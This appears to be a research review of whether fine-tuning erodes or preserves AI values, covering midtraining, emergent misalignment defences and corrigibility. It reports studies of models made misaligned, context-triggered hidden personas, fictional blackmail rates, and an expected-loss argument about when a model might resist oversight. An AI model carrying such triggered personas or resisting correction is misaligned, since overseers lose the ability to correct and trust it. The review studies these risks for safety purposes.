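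Each control would need several training runs, since a single unlucky run can produce a difference of two or three percentage points. The models would also have to start with the same rate of misbehaviour and learn the bad advice equally well.

The same models could then learn a harmless task and receive training to correct a fault, such as excessive flattery. All three studies pushed models only towards harm, so they can't show whether a persona that resists training on bad medical advice would also resist a developer's attempt to improve it.

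## Do values installed earlier in training last longer?

Post-training is short compared with pretraining, so the values a model learns from it may be the easiest part of the model to lose. If so, developers might do better to teach values during pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this fragility to elasticity, the tendency of an aligned model to return to its pretrained behaviour when fine-tuned further. Several later studies build on this explanation.

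### The elasticity account

The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next word a probability of 1/2, it can encode that word in one bit. A word with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits, so better predictions make a shorter file. Ji and colleagues treat the model as a compressor of limited capacity that has to handle a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset together. The shortest total file comes from favouring the large dataset. When a little new data arrives, the fit to both gets worse, but by very different amounts:

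$$\frac{\text{worsening on alignment data}}{\text{worsening on pretraining data}} \approx \text{constant} \times \frac{\text{size of pretraining data}}{\text{size of alignment data}}$$

If the constant is 1 and the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, new data that worsens the fit to pretraining by 0.001 worsens the fit to the alignment data by 1. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

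The theorem assumes that the data follow a power law, which the paper lists as its main theoretical limitation. The theorem also describes a model trained on all the data together, so training order plays no part. By this argument, values should last longer if they take up more of the training text, but moving the same text to an earlier stage shouldn't help.

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. To test for it, they fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and vice versa. Training loss was lower for the later copies trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, though one gap was as small as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Training loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the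 earlier copies may simply have written more predictable text.

Rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. The researchers trained copies of Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Copies trained on more safe answers started out safer, but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The higher starting point could account for the faster decline, but the lower finish is harder to explain. Rebound was also stronger in larger models and after longer pretraining. The effect of pretraining may be related to the sensitivity that Springer, Goyal and colleagues found in overtrained models.

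The second round of training taught the opposite behaviour directly, so it's hard to tell a return to pretrained behaviour from ordinary learning. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, avoided this problem by using harmless data. They fine-tuned models on 3,000 ordinary instructions with either large gradients, which change the weights most, or moderate ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the high-gradient examples raised the success rate of attacks from 2.1% to 18.4%, while the moderate-gradient ones raised it to 5.8%. The high-gradient examples also left the model's output closer to the pretrained model's than the moderate-gradient ones did (a divergence of 0.14 versus 0.18) and further from the aligned model's (0.25 versus 0.17).

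This only modestly supports elasticity. Many of the high-gradient examples had very short answers, so part of the movement may have been a change of format. The gradients pointed only weakly back towards the pretrained weights in the final layer, and not at all in the middle layers.

### Two ways to last longer

One value can outlast another because it started out stronger or because it fades more slowly. Only slower fading would mean the value is harder to change. In this invented example, three models go through further training unrelated to the value, and the scores measure how strongly each model still expresses it.

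| Steps of unrelated training | Ordinary model | Higher start | Slower decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

After 2,000 steps, the second and third models are level, so you couldn't tell them apart from a single late measurement. The second model also stays ahead of the ordinary one throughout, even though both lose half their remaining strength every 1,000 steps, so a lasting lead isn't enough to show slower decay.

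### Reflections from the start of pretraining

Minder and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of timing, because their early and late versions learned from the same text. They had a language model judge about a tenth of the pretraining documents against a constitution, writing a first-person reflection on each. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text. About half the annotated text was harmless, so that the persona would not appear only next to harmful material.

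The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the reflections throughout, some only during midtraining (training on documents towards the end of pretraining or just after it), and some not at all. The models with early reflections followed the constitution best and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. Late reflections alone had little effect on these values, but they protected against jailbreaks at least as well as early ones.

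The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Values weakened in every model but stayed stronger in the models with early reflections. Refusals fell sharply, with the success rate of one set of harmful requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection against this. In separate runs, the researchers mixed 3,000 safety examples from post-training into the chemistry data, equal to 5% of its size. The success rate stayed at about 2%, and the models kept most of their values.

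Values and refusals therefore seem to differ in stability, although part of the difference may come from the measurements. The researchers scored values by the probabilities a model gave to fixed options, but counted an attack as successful if the model complied in any of five written answers. A small shift in the model could leave its preferred option unchanged and still make one of the five answers harmful.

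The benefit of starting early also depended on post-training, since in the moral dilemmas it appeared only when the post-training answers came from the same persona as the reflections. Another experiment gives more direct evidence that something carries over from pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. A model with early reflections still cited that article 21% as often as usual, on average, while a model without reflections never cited it.

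### When late training was enough

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found much less benefit from starting early. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, with and without invented articles, stories and research papers about AIs that behaved well in high-stakes situations. Given a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned one 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. On questions the researchers had not used to generate documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

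After post-training, the rate was 13.2% for the model that had seen the documents throughout and 15.2% for a model that had seen them only in the last 1% of its base training. The second model had read less than a tenth as many of the added tokens, about 500 million compared with 5.5 billion, so late training was far more efficient per token. Each condition had only one model, so the gap of two percentage points could be chance.

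Model size doesn't obviously explain the disagreement with Minder and colleagues. They found that the benefit of starting early grew with scale, yet Tice and colleagues' models were larger and read at least as much text. The training data and tests differed more. Tice and colleagues' documents described AIs making the kinds of choice that appeared in the test. Minder and colleagues' reflections mostly concerned ordinary web pages, so a model had to apply its values to less familiar situations in the dilemmas. Late training may be enough to teach expected behaviour, while broader values may need more time. But Minder and colleagues' late reflections also had little effect on answers to questions about the constitution itself, which were much closer to the training material.

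Post-training is another plausible cause. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 2.15 million standard conversations and then did preference training, but matched neither stage to their added documents. When Minder and colleagues left out the matching, the early advantage in the dilemmas did not appear. Standard post-training could have hidden a similar advantage in Tice and colleagues' models.

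A better starting point also didn't protect against every kind of later training. Tice and colleagues report that their models' alignment persisted through harmless fine-tuning, but that the added documents did not reduce emergent misalignment.

### A small amount of contrary data

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how much opposition a midtrained motive could withstand. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of allocation rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens of documents about one of these motives, and then on ordinary instructions. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 sample decisions for which both motives led to the same choice.

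The documents determined which motive the model learned from these ambiguous examples. When the motives conflicted in later tests, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the last stage with 164 of the examples, or 2%, favouring the opposite motive. After this, the charter-trained model followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The charter-trained model could still describe its rules, and it stated a preference for them about as often as before.

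The other 8,028 examples gave no evidence about which motive was right, which may help explain how 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens. By the rough odds arithmetic of the persona selection model, twenty examples that each favoured the new motive by 2 to 1 would overturn a million-to-one preference for the old one.

Data volume alone doesn't easily explain the result either, since the much larger set of documents lost out to the smaller one. The charter motive may have fallen further because ordinary pretraining already inclines models towards profit. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they didn't install the same motive at different points in training. Their experiment shows that midtraining can be brittle, but not whether starting earlier would have helped.

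### Wash-out under harmless training

Contrary data is a demanding test, but developers more often train a model on something unrelated. This can cause wash-out, in which a behaviour fades even though the new training doesn't target it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) measured wash-out in two released versions of Qwen3-32B. Both had been trained on example answers based on a philosophy of impermanence, to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. One had first been trained on documents discussing that philosophy, a method introduced in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The test used fictional scenarios in which the model could commit murder or smuggle out protected data.

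The researchers then trained both versions on generic questions with answers written by the original Qwen model. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, while the midtrained version had lost 39%. In a separate testing session before this training, the midtrained version misbehaved in 4.3% of cases, compared with 12.3% for the other version. Each loss is measured against that version's own improvement, so the midtrained version's better start alone doesn't explain its smaller loss.

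This is the most direct evidence that values installed earlier can decay more slowly, but each curve comes from a single training run. The midtrained version also received more training on its values, so its advantage could come from the amount of training rather than the timing.

The timing of harmless data mattered in another of de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments. Training Qwen on example answers written by Claude lowered its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from about 70% to 48%. About 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions restored most of the loss. When the researchers mixed these answers in from the start, misbehaviour stayed at 4%. In an earlier run that added them after the values training, it was 41%, about the same as in the original model. Minder and colleagues' 5% replay instead repeated safety examples during the later training.

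In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals, one using documents and the other using questions with answers. They then trained both copies on unrelated instructions. The copy trained on documents showed more compassion before this second stage, but its compassion declined faster during it.

| Unrelated examples | Compassion score after documents | Compassion score after questions and answers | Lead |
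|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The initial lead may come more from quantity than from format, because the documents supplied about 27 times as many tokens about compassion. Forgetting also doesn't fully explain why the lead vanished, since training on the unrelated instructions eventually raised the score of the copy trained on questions and answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the effect also lasted poorly because they added the documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs beforehand.

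### What reinforcement learning leaves in place

Commercial models also go through a great deal of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents to train a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One version was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained on maths, coding and reasoning, but not on safety.

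The harm from the documents about badly behaved AIs was clearest on questions similar to the documents, and it tended to disappear during reasoning training. The documents about good behaviour gave a small advantage that lasted on those questions but did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests. The advantage may never have existed on those tests, so its absence there does not show that it faded. In chat, models trained on either set of documents were at least as well aligned as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment failures may make the topic more salient to a model, regardless of how the stories end.

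Baines and colleagues saw a related weakness in a Gemma model. Charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control model when the last training stage used example decisions, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

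Anthropic obtained more lasting effects in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) by training a base version of Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training persisted through reinforcement learning. But alignment also improved during reinforcement learning in the comparison model, which was not trained on the documents. The experiment therefore tested whether the values survived training that itself improved alignment, which is easier than surviving training that erodes them.

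The content of the training mattered as well as its timing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests that tempted it to act unethically. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, produced a similar improvement. The model trained on this dataset also did better on a broader audit, so the improvement extended beyond the original tests.

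De la Fuente and Conmy reproduced the benefit of giving reasons in a toy experiment. They trained a small model to put the answers to maths problems in a box. After training on examples alone, the model boxed about 10% of its answers to other questions. When a sentence stating the rule came before each example answer, the model boxed 94.5%. With a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes, it still boxed 62.5%, so the content of the reason explains only part of the gain.

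### A higher start, and perhaps slower decay

There is much better evidence that earlier training gives values a higher starting point than that it slows their decay. Training on documents or reflections before post-training often gives a model stronger values at first, though the gain may not carry over to very different tasks. De la Fuente and Conmy also found slower decay, but in one run and without matching the amount of training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found a faster decline, though their document training came late. Minder and colleagues matched the text and found that their early models kept a lead, but a higher start with ordinary decay would also produce that result.

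To test this directly, researchers could teach models the same values from the same text at different stages of training, then measure those values repeatedly during further, harmless training. They would need several runs of each model and one comparison in which the early and late versions began the harmless training with equally strong values. If the early version still lost a smaller share of its values, the timing itself would be making them harder to change. Equal losses would mean that early training gave no such protection, and developers would still need to replay examples of the values during later fine-tunes.

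## Can a model learn a new task and keep its persona?

A model can usually learn a new task and keep its persona, according to the standard tests. Researchers have found several ways to fine-tune a model on a narrow task while keeping its answers to unrelated questions almost as well aligned as before. However, some of these methods stop the model from learning certain tasks, and with others the persona changes when a prompt resembles the training data.

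Most of the evidence comes from tasks that are harmful in themselves, such as writing insecure code or giving bad advice, because harmless tasks seldom change the persona enough to test a method of protecting it. Training a model on such harmful tasks can have legitimate uses. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that writes convincing but wrong medical advice to test medical students, and must still be truthful when it grades their answers.

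### Stopping before the persona changes

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code. They compared these with copies trained on secure code, and looked for the last point at which the two did not differ significantly in alignment. Seven training runs, involving five models, ended in misalignment. At that last point, the models in these runs had learned 93% of the task on average. The figure was at least 90% in five of the runs, and 87% and 75% in the other two.

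The invented model of emergent misalignment doesn't predict this gap. Its persona and task variables rise together from the first step, so a model that had learned 93% of the task would also show 93% of the persona change. But real task scores have a ceiling. Once a model writes insecure code almost every time, more training keeps changing the weights but can barely raise the score. The gap may also look wider than it is, because a small persona change can be real without being statistically significant.

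The ceiling may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no learning schedule that kept a model better aligned for the same fit to the training data. A model can get a nearly perfect score on a task well before it fits the training examples as closely as it could.

The safe point ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in another, so a developer would have to test saved copies during each run. Customers who fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service can't do this because they don't get the intermediate copies. Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, which kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

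Early stopping failed when the task was close to the trait that the researchers wanted to protect. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and none could learn 90% of the task before that happened. This is partly because the task and the alignment test overlap. The test includes questions about human safety, and a model that has learned to give dangerous advice will do badly on those. Truthfulness on other subjects was easier to protect, and fell in seven of the 12 models. The researchers assessed early stopping in six cases, and in four of them the model could learn at least 90% of the task before truthfulness fell.

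Even with insecure code, two runs lost truthfulness almost immediately. At its last safe point, one model had learned 6% of the task and the other had learned none of it.

### Penalties and added data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared methods that a company could build into its fine-tuning service. One adds a penalty for departing from the original model's answers:

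$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{KL}$$

KL is the divergence between the new and original answer probabilities, measured on the training examples, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Another method mixes ordinary, harmless conversations into the training data. The researchers looked for conversations that would do most to counteract misalignment, and gave each one a score:

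$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

$L$ is a model's average loss per token on the answer, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops answers with an unusually low loss from dominating. If an aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on an answer and misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. If the misaligned models average 1.1, the score is about 0.1. A malicious character would be unlikely to give a high-scoring answer, so training on one pushes the model away from that character. The researchers removed refusals because they had made the model's other answers less coherent, and added top-scoring conversations equal to 5% of the original data.

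The table gives the results for these methods, preventative steering (adding an "evil" persona vector during training) and inoculation prompting (asking for the unwanted trait in the training prompts). The first two columns show averages over four harmful datasets. The other three are for harmless tasks that the researchers taught in separate runs.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject | Redefined arithmetic | Questions in Faroese | Maths by reinforcement learning |
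|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Selected safety data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% | 91.3% (random data) |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the redefined arithmetic at all, a task that swapped the meanings of symbols such as + and ×. The penalty applies to any change in the answers, even if it has nothing to do with the persona. Once + means something else, the original model gives the correct answer a very low probability, so the penalty for that answer is large. The model learned Faroese without difficulty, perhaps because a new language conflicts less with what it already does.

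Preventative steering failed on a different task. The 3-billion-parameter model in the reinforcement learning test scored 66.3% before training. Steering at the usual strength made it much worse, and at a fifth of that strength it learned nothing. Steering it towards evil probably spoiled the attempts it was learning from.

Selected safety data protected the persona about as well as either of these methods, without clearly hurting performance on any task. Its main drawback was that about 13% of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 1% under the KL penalty and 18% with no protection. Most of the figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little. A penalty on changes in the model's activations, rather than its answers, had almost no effect on misalignment.

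Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, object to treating a narrow bad habit as the task, because doing so favours methods that stop a model from generalising anything, whereas a developer usually wants a new skill to work everywhere. They built nine tests in which the training data showed a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one, the data was dangerous sports advice written in French, and the model was meant to learn to speak French on any subject without giving dangerous advice on any. A KL penalty on unrelated conversations did worst overall. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often taught the model less of the wanted one, though the uncertainty was large.

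### Asking for the unwanted trait

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues). The developer trains the model on prompts with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once that instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. The instruction already made the model answer in Spanish during training, so the training did less to make Spanish its default.

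Under the persona selection model, this could also protect a persona. In the earlier example, a malicious Assistant was twice as likely as a well-meaning one to give each bad answer, so seven examples overturned odds of 99 to 1. If the prompt includes an instruction to be malicious, a well-meaning Assistant that follows instructions might give the bad answer almost as often as a malicious one. If the malicious one were only 1% more likely to give it, overturning the same odds would take about 460 examples.

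Tan and colleagues found that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code, and did about as well on knowledge tests as models trained without the instruction. The instruction's meaning mattered, since one that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a similarly worded one that mentioned only writing code did not.

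*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that misalignment fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Kaczér and colleagues got a much smaller reduction in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, though the method worked better in a 32-billion-parameter one.

Wichers and colleagues showed that a model can learn a useful skill from flawed examples this way. They trained a Qwen model on code that passed the one visible test but failed others. With two of the four instructions they tried, which asked for this kind of cheating, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training.

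But inoculation prompting is sensitive to wording. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, even when they had stopped flattering the user. Wichers and colleagues note that a developer must know the unwanted behaviour in advance, and that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful instructions.

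Some of the apparent protection may have little to do with what the instruction asks for. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke found that removing an irrelevant training prompt, such as a fact about Venus, could also suppress what a model had learned, including wanted traits. The model had apparently tied its new behaviour to the prompt's fixed wording. Using thousands of rephrasings restored many of the wanted traits, but usually some of the unwanted ones too. Each result came from a single training run.

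Riché, Tan and colleagues use adapters instead of prompts. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait, freeze it while they train a second on the task, and then discard the first. This also works for behaviour that no prompt can produce, such as using a cipher the model hasn't learned yet. The simplest version strongly suppressed unwanted traits but preserved less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting did.

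### A persona that depends on the prompt

A model can pass the usual tests after these treatments and still have learned the bad persona. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

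Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations gave the same result. When the standard questions included an instruction to format each answer as Python code, models trained on only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers. At 20% insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers was 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1. Without the formatting instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

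Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o's rate was 0.4% with the formatting instruction, still about ten times the rate without it.

These results also change how to interpret Betley and colleagues' apparently harmless control, in which users asked for insecure code to teach a class. When Dubiński and colleagues put the standard questions inside a similar request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The referee who suggested that mentioning a class could act as a cue was therefore at least partly right for GPT-4.1.

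Inoculated models can misbehave on prompts that nobody would think to test. A GPT-4.1 model inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction also misbehaved when told to be "maximally truth-seeking", unlike the original model. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against adopting Hitler's persona by telling them to adopt an unexpected character. Telling these models never to adopt one could then bring out the persona. With the original inoculation prompt, they identified as Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31% of the time for models without inoculation.

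*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in its inoculation prompts and similarly found that prompts negating the instruction often still produced misbehaviour.

A prompt's wording only roughly predicts whether it will act as a trigger. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared the activations that different prompts produced with those from the inoculated training examples. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this similarity had a correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. The rate was 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. Some of that 48.1% may be the model just following the prompt, which calls for malice.

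Some kinds of training leave weaker triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the training answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to other questions were misaligned under the same prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and two similar prompts no longer had any effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on data without written reasoning and 3.1% after training on data with it. Removing the reasoning but keeping the same answers raised the rate only to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for only part of the difference.

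Both conditions are common in reinforcement learning. This may help explain why inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% when Anthropic researchers tried it in a realistic training process, a result Dubiński and colleagues discuss. The Anthropic tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so some prompts could still trigger misalignment.

A persona that seems unchanged may therefore have become two, one for ordinary prompts and one for prompts that resemble the training data. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 25% of the prompts that resemble its training data and to no others. If 2% of real prompts are of this kind, 0.5% of all answers will be misaligned, but a test made up of ordinary questions won't reveal any of them. The share could be much higher for a specialised model. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge forms will use it mostly on discharge forms,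 so if some of the training data was bad, nearly every prompt could trigger misaligned answers.

### Where the cost comes from

| Method | Persona preserved on standard tests | Task learned | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Yes for insecure code, no for medical advice | 93% of insecure code on average | Some traits change as soon as the task does |
| KL penalty | Mostly | Faroese and maths, but not redefined arithmetic | Blocks answers the original model found unlikely |
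| Selected safety data | Mostly | About as well as without protection | More incoherent answers than a KL penalty, and possibly hidden triggers |
| Inoculation prompting | Varies with the model and wording | Usually, though wanted traits can weaken too | Unpredictable triggers |

The method caused the failures on redefined arithmetic and reinforcement learning. When the researchers mixed in safety data instead, the model learned both tasks as well as usual, so it could learn either one without losing its persona. But these experiments started from ordinary assistants and didn't test whether a more stable persona would have slowed the learning.

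A trade-off is more likely when the task and the unwanted trait overlap. For example, preventative steering kept Chen and Arditi's model from hallucinating more, but it also made the model learn fewer new facts. Early stopping failed in every model fine-tuned on reckless medical advice.

Even this tradeoff may depend on the method. Kaczér and colleagues' model trained with selected safety data gave bad medical answers as often as an unprotected one (52%), but its misalignment on general questions was 1.5% rather than 19.8%. Dubiński and colleagues class this method as data mixing, so prompts about medicine may still bring out the bad persona. Early stopping isn't clearly safer. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek model did no worse than one trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen model did as badly as the fully trained Qwen model.

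Whether a context-dependent persona is a problem depends on what the developer wanted. A model that gives bad advice only in exercises for medical students is working as intended. But if the bad advice came from errors in the training data, anyone who tested the model only on other subjects would miss the fault, because it appears only in certain contexts.

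## Can developers still correct a persona built to last?

Developers can quickly restore a persona that a bad fine-tune has displaced, but no experiment has shown whether they could still revise a persona they had trained to last. Suppose a company trains its assistant to keep a stable character, then discovers that the character includes flattering users. The same training that slows harmful fine-tuning could also slow the company's attempt to remove the flattery.

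Fine-tuning calculates each update from the examples and the score in the same way whether a thief or the developer runs it. A persona can therefore resist the thief's training and accept the developer's only if their data differ. Harmful examples usually contradict good values, so good values might slow harmful training selectively. But if the model's values are mistaken, the developer's corrections will contradict them, and the same resistance might slow those corrections.

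### Firm values or revisable ones

One reason to give a model firm values is that the people who control it may misuse it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, warns that an AI that always submits to correction is only as good as the people correcting it. Thieves could steal the weights, or a group inside the company could bypass its official procedures. In either case, nothing would restrain a model that behaved well only because its controllers approved. Anthropic therefore wants Claude's own values to keep it from clearly unethical actions.

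The case for keeping values open to revision is that nobody can yet verify them. Training can give a model flawed values without the developer intending it, and the model itself may be unable to report them. Anthropic compares four cases:

| | The model supports human oversight | The model doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | Very little lost | Catastrophe may well not happen, but only through luck |
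| Bad values | People can avert a disaster | Possible catastrophe |

The argument depends on how likely the model's values are to be good or bad, and on how much harm would follow in each case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deferring to people does 1 unit of harm if the model's values are good, and that bad values do 100 units if nobody can correct them. With a 10% chance of bad values, deferring does 0.9 units of harm on average and not deferring does 10. The two are equal when the chance of bad values is about 1%, so better ways of checking values would weaken the case for deference. Anthropic likewise plans to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

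This calculation assumes that the overseers mean well. If there were also a 5% chance that they would use their control to cause a loss of 100, which a resisting model would have prevented, the expected loss from deferring would be about 5.9. At 10%, it would exceed the expected loss from not deferring. Anthropic wants Claude to defer somewhat more than would ultimately be ideal, and acknowledges that it may later regret restricting a model that was trustworthy all along.

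A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Claude’s new constitution* reports that some people think long-term values are themselves a danger, because a model that cares about the greater good could decide to subvert oversight for its sake. A model that only follows its current instructions has less reason to subvert oversight, but it also has less reason to refuse bad instructions.

### Restoring a displaced persona

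The clearest evidence of recovery comes from Wang and colleagues, who misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then restored it with about 120 examples of secure code. In OpenAI's summary, misalignment fell to 0% after 30 steps of four examples each. In the paper, Wang and colleagues report 0.1% after 35 steps and attribute it to a single ambiguous answer.

The repair took about 2% as many examples as the 6,000 used to cause the damage, although fewer might have been enough to cause it. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Rao and colleagues also found that answer length explained much of the rapid realignment in their own models, which is another reason for caution.

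Wang and colleagues don't claim that light retraining can fix every fault. Their version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject, and fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this worse. That fine-tuning wasn't an attempt to correct the fault, but the result shows that harmless data doesn't always restore good behaviour.

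In the successful repair, the corrective data restored a persona that GPT-4o already had from much longer training, and a firmer persona might have been even easier to restore. Correcting a fault in the original persona would mean undoing some of that training, so a firmer persona would be harder to correct. Quick recovery from a bad fine-tune therefore isn't evidence that a persona is easy to revise.

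### What retraining leaves behind

Retraining can leave some misalignment that standard tests miss. After Dubiński and colleagues retrained their insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary conversations, it passed the standard alignment questions and was about as truthful as the original model. But when the prompt asked for Python formatting, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. This is a case of conditional misalignment.

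This is a small residue, about three of the 800 answers the researchers requested from each model. But in one retrained GPT-4o, the misbehaviour was concentrated in two of the eight questions, so an average over all eight understates the problem on those two. Retraining on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave consistent results. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which misbehaviour tied to certain contexts remained after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard part of post-training.

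The choice of corrective data may explain some of the misbehaviour that remained. General conversations contain few of the coding cues that triggered it, so training on them could do little to change how the model responded to those cues. Secure code might have worked better, since in experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on it reduced insecure coding more than training on health advice did. But developers can match corrective data to a fault only once they know where the fault came from.

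Examining a model's internal features might reveal problems that ordinary questions miss. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored 0% on their main misalignment test. A developer could check the same feature after a repair, but it may not detect every kind of problem that remains.

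### Making correction part of the persona

If training can make a persona last, developers could include acceptance of correction among the traits it preserves. An AI with this trait is called "corrigible", a term from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced that paper, uses the term for an AI that goes along with whatever its makers consider a correction, even though agents usually have an incentive to resist. They have this incentive because an agent will usually achieve less of its goal if someone shuts it down or changes the goal.

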